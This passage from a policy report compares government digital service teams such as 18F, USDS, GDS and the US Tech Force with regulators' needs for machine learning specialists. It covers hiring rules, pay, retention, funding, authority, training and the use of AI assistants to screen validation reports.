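These losses matter for proposals to share machine learning specialists among regulators. At 18F's top rate in 2016, $205 an hour, a three-week review of one model would have cost about $24,600. A small water regulator might decide not to request a review at that price. Direct government funding, which the Alan Turing Institute proposed for its hub, would remove that obstacle.

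Skilled teams also made large mistakes. GDS built an identity-checking service called Verify and expected 25 million people to use it by 2020. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2019 that only 3.6 million had signed up and that fewer than half of attempts to verify an identity succeeded. In the United States, GSA's inspector general found in 2023 that officials had told agencies that Login.gov, a government sign-in service, met a federal standard for checking identities when it did not (Federal News Network, *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*, 2025). An auditor can catch such a false claim by checking it against the written standard, which takes less engineering skill than building the service, but regulators have few standards that precise for AI models.

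### What happened in 2025

Neither American team had its own authorizing law. On January 20, 2025, President Trump renamed USDS the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency that Elon Musk led, and told it to help cut spending and staff as well as modernize software. USDS had employed more than 200 people in late 2024, and in February 2025 the administration dismissed dozens of them. One former employee estimated the number at about 50 in Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (2025). According to interviews in WHYY's *Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE*, the number was 40, including only one engineer. Most of the others were designers, product managers and people who handled hiring or contracts.

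Even so, the team lost technical staff when 21 of the original employees resigned later that month, writing that they would not use their skills to "compromise core government systems" (CBS News, *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign*). The new organization also had high turnover. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identified 206 people who worked on the initiative from within the president's office, and at least 128 of them had left by the end of January 2026.

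GSA closed 18F overnight at the end of February 2025, calling it non-critical, and about 85 people lost their jobs. The team had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies by its tenth anniversary in 2024. Eighty former employees appealed, arguing that the administration had targeted them unlawfully (Heckman (2025), in *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE*). In Britain, by contrast, the government merged GDS with other central digital teams in January 2025 and gave it a broader role.

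### The US Tech Force

The federal government lost almost 20,000 technology workers in 2025, as part of a wider reduction. Staffing at 22 large agencies fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11%, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, started the US Tech Force to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year terms.

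Tech Force began slowly. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that agencies had hired 180 to 200 people, of whom ten had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the goal of 1,000, and one new engineer for every 40 technology workers who left. The program is still large by past standards, since the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

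The slow start came from delays after qualified candidates had been found, not from a lack of candidates. In a June 2 memo, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and other schemes were available immediately. But agency personnel offices were not used to hiring from a central list and were unsure which rules applied, and the Department of Energy's chief information officer complained that getting new people started took too long.

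Tech Force may help regulators less than its size suggests because it mainly recruits beginners. The first person to start at OPM had graduated from college the year before. A recent graduate can clean up an agency's data or build a tool for tracking complaints, but telling a bank's head of modeling that a validation is worthless takes more experience. Companies will probably win arguments with a regulator whose only specialist is 23. OPM plans more programs for particular departments, like the one it began for NASA in March. One for infrastructure regulators could look for people with ten years' experience of testing models.

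### Hiring fast and hiring well

Federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a job. They can hire faster with "direct-hire authority", which lets them skip ranking candidates and giving veterans the usual preference. But an agency that uses it has to consider applicants in the order they applied and take those who meet the minimum qualifications.

This rule works badly for specialists. Suppose 200 applicants meet the minimum for a machine learning post, but only 20 of them would notice that a company had reused its test data. If a regulator hires the first three, there is about a 73% chance that none of them would notice.

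18F's parent division used direct-hire authority to hire quickly but still tried to select the best applicants, and it closed some job advertisements after one day. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA's Technology Transformation Services Violated Hiring Rules and Overpaid Incentives* (2025) found that this broke the rules and disadvantaged veterans, who made up 9% of the division's staff, compared with 26% of GSA's. The division's managers disputed the auditors' method. The auditors had a fair point about the law, but following it strictly would have forced the division to either hire slowly or choose applicants arbitrarily.

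For Tech Force, OPM tests candidates centrally in three rounds, including a technical assessment, and then shares the resulting list with every agency (Federal News Network, 2026). Agencies can hold another interview. Central testing is especially useful for a regulator with no machine learning staff, which would struggle to write or mark the technical test itself.

### Pay and careers

Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000, while the US Digital Corps, an older federal program for early-career staff, starts its fellows in Washington at $86,000. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, and leading AI companies pay far more.

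But a regulator that reviews demand forecasts and credit scores does not have to match OpenAI's salaries. The median American data scientist earned about $113,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, well within the federal scale. Pay is a bigger obstacle for the EPA and the road safety regulator, which mostly use the ordinary federal scale, than for the main US banking agencies, which set their own salaries, usually above it. This is another reason to be careful about treating finance as typical.

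British departments have had trouble filling even ordinary technical jobs. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the digital and data posts advertised across the civil service in 2024 went unfilled.

When technical staff serve short terms, regulators lose time to vacancies and training, which salary comparisons don't measure. If a regulator with six machine learning posts took five months to replace anyone who left, and each newcomer needed six months to learn how the industry works, every departure would leave one of the six posts without a fully trained person for eleven months.

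| Length of stay | Share of the time that a post is fully productive | Equivalent number of experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 62% | 3.7 |
| Four years | 79% | 4.8 |
| Ten years | 91% | 5.5 |

A website designer can be useful within weeks, so two-year terms suited 18F better than they would suit an energy regulator. Tech Force does not necessarily expect its recruits to stay, though a House bill would make it easier for them to do so (Newhouse (2026), *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The Digital Corps was designed to lead to permanent jobs, and it graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles (2026), *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). But as of May it had not taken in a new class since President Trump returned to office.

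### Technologists inside American regulators

Technical teams inside regulators are a closer comparison than service teams. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy, opened an Office of Technology in February 2023. The FTC said it could no longer rely only on hiring experts case by case and wanted a central team, including people who knew machine learning, that could join any investigation. The office was to double the agency's number of technologists, according to FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology*. Its founding head had worked at USDS, so the service teams also trained people whom regulators later hired.

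An FTC case from April 2025 shows how a regulator can use a test to challenge a claim about AI. A company called Workado advertised a tool that it said could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance, because the company had built the model to classify academic writing, a problem known as distribution shift. The FTC made the company stop claiming accuracy that it could not support. It isn't clear how much the Office of Technology contributed. The test itself would have been easy, because anyone could use the product and 20 sample texts would have been enough to reveal the gap. A detector that is really 98% accurate would get at least 19 right about 94% of the time, while one that is 53% accurate would usually get about 11. A regulator would find it much harder to check a grid operator's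 forecasting model, which is private.

The office survived the change of administration, at least in name. FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) still listed it in December of that year, and FTC's *Bureau Directors*, an undated list, names an acting chief technology officer. The office's funding is less certain. In 2025 the commission asked Congress to cut its total budget by $42.1 million, to $383.6 million (FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025)). A year later it asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 posts (FTC (2026)). Its chairman justified the increase by citing the cost of lawsuits and the need for economists, lawyers and paralegals, according to MLex (2026). He did not mention technologists, though a remark to a reporter is weak evidence of whom the agency will hire.

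The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders' treatment of their customers, set out in 2022 to recruit about 25 technologists. Its *Supervisory Highlights* of January 2025 describes a check that sector regulators seldom manage. Examination teams looked at lenders whose credit scoring models gave worse results to Black and Hispanic applicants. A lender can defend such a model by showing that the model is needed to predict who will repay. The teams used free, publicly available software to build alternative models, some of which seemed to reduce the differences while predicting about as well. They told the lenders to search for better alternatives themselves.

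This is probably the clearest case in which a regulator's machine learning work showed that a firm's model was worse than it had to be. The teams could not have shown this by reading the lenders' reports. They had to obtain the data, train models and compare the results, which required legal access as well as skill.

In February 2025 new leadership told the CFPB's staff to stop almost all work. The chief technologist resigned, and the bureau dismissed dozens of probationary and fixed-term employees. In November it proposed that its lending rules no longer cover the kind of discrimination the technical teams had been testing for, in which a policy that looks neutral has unequal effects. Unlike 18F, the CFPB was created by law, but that did not protect its technical work once its leadership no longer wanted it.

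### Money for British regulators

In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. Divided equally among ten regulators, it would pay each of them about seven specialists for one year at the AI Security Institute's top salary, with nothing left for computers. The total is less than a sixth of the institute's annual spending. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged it clearly insufficient. In January 2025 the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a review written for the government, recommended more funding for regulators' AI capabilities and called some of the needs urgent.

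A one-time grant pays for training or software more easily than for permanent staff, because a regulator can't commit to a long-term salary with one year's funding. Regulators that charge the companies they oversee can make that commitment more easily. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is funded this way and said in 2024 that it had about 60 AI experts. It belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose pilot advice service received about £2 million from the government. A small regulator outside the forum has neither Ofcom's income nor routine contact with its experts.

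### How far the comparison holds

Digital service teams build things, and people can see whether they work. If a new benefits form raises the completion rate from 60% to 80%, the team will know within days. A regulator's specialist finds faults in other organizations' systems, and success is harder to see because it means that a failure does not happen.

In the earlier example, one in ten AI systems is unsafe, and a good reviewer cuts the share of unsafe systems that pass from 60% to 15%. A specialist who reviews 20 systems a year therefore stops about 0.9 unsafe ones. If each would have failed badly once in five years, a year of reviews prevents an average of 0.18 failures in the following year. The work may be worth far more than the salary, but the specialist will have nothing to show a finance ministry looking for savings. Even 18F, which had finished hundreds of projects, could not persuade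 the administration that it was essential.

| | Service team | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The client invites the team in and shares its data | A company may resist, so the regulator needs a legal right to the model and the data |
| Computing | The team can often use the client's systems | The regulator needs somewhere secure to run a company's model |
| Authority | The client decides whether to use the work | Somebody has to be able to delay an approval on a specialist's advice |
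| Evidence of success | Users finish a task more easily | An accident does not happen |

The lesson about authority carries over best to regulators. Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016) reports that USDS's first head told Congress his teams did well when they were small, worked on an urgent problem and had the support of the agency's leaders. GAO found in 2016 that only one of the four agencies it looked at had defined how its digital team should work with its chief information officer. The equivalent for a regulator is to decide in advance what happens when a machine learning specialist thinks a test is too weak but the lead inspector wants to approve the system. Without such a rule, others can easily ignore the specialist's objections.

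Regulators can also learn from the service teams' hiring record, with some caution. Ball argues that traditional regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough to advanced AI, and Tech Force's first months support that. But 18F and the UK AI Security Institute each hired more than 100 people within about three years. Governments can hire quickly when leaders prioritize a team, which they have rarely done for water or rail regulators.

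### Training, secondment and AI tools

Training existing inspectors avoids most of the hiring problem. An experienced grid inspector already knows the industry and may stay for another 15 years. A short course could teach them to ask how many versions of a model the developers tried, or whether the test included unusual weather, but it would not teach them to build the CFPB's alternative models.

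Regulators could measure what training achieves instead of counting how many people attended. For example, an agency could prepare 40 validation reports, plant a known flaw in 20 of them, and give them to trained inspectors, untrained inspectors and specialists. If trained inspectors found 14 of the flaws, untrained inspectors found six and specialists found 16, the agency would have good reason to spend money on courses. The exercise would also give specialists some of the visible results that their ordinary work lacks.

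Secondment brings in experienced people for a short time. Presidential Innovation Fellows are technologists who spend a limited term at federal agencies, and GSA says the 2026 class has 17 members. Tech Force also borrows managers from private companies, though only three or four were about to start in May. The Justice Department has agreed that these managers may keep their deferred pay from their employers, which worries some ethics experts. OPM lists OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partner companies.

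Borrowing an expert who still has an outside employer may be acceptable for rebuilding a benefits website, but a regulator has more reason to worry because the expert might review a product that employer sells. Disclosure rules help only if agencies apply them. When GAO asked about people working on the DOGE initiative, nine agencies provided information on 64 of them, of whom 38 had filed financial disclosures with those agencies. Some of the rest may have filed elsewhere, but the president's office did not provide its records. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by borrowing from universities, national laboratories or other regulators.

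AI tools can take over part of the work, such as searching a sector's validation reports for gaps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports have a serious flaw, and an AI assistant flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Specialists would then have 180 reports to review instead of 1,000, and would miss ten flawed ones. If each specialist can review 20 reports a year, the regulator would need nine specialists instead of 50.

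When the UK's Department for Business and Trade tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, staff who used it summarized reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analyzed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and current ones can write and run the code for many standard tests, including retraining a demand model without its hottest days. The regulator still has to get the operator's data and decide which test matters. It also has to check whether the assistant catches 90% of the flaws, which it could do with the same 40 prepared reports. If the company used the same AI model to write its validation report, the assistant may miss the same flaws the company did.
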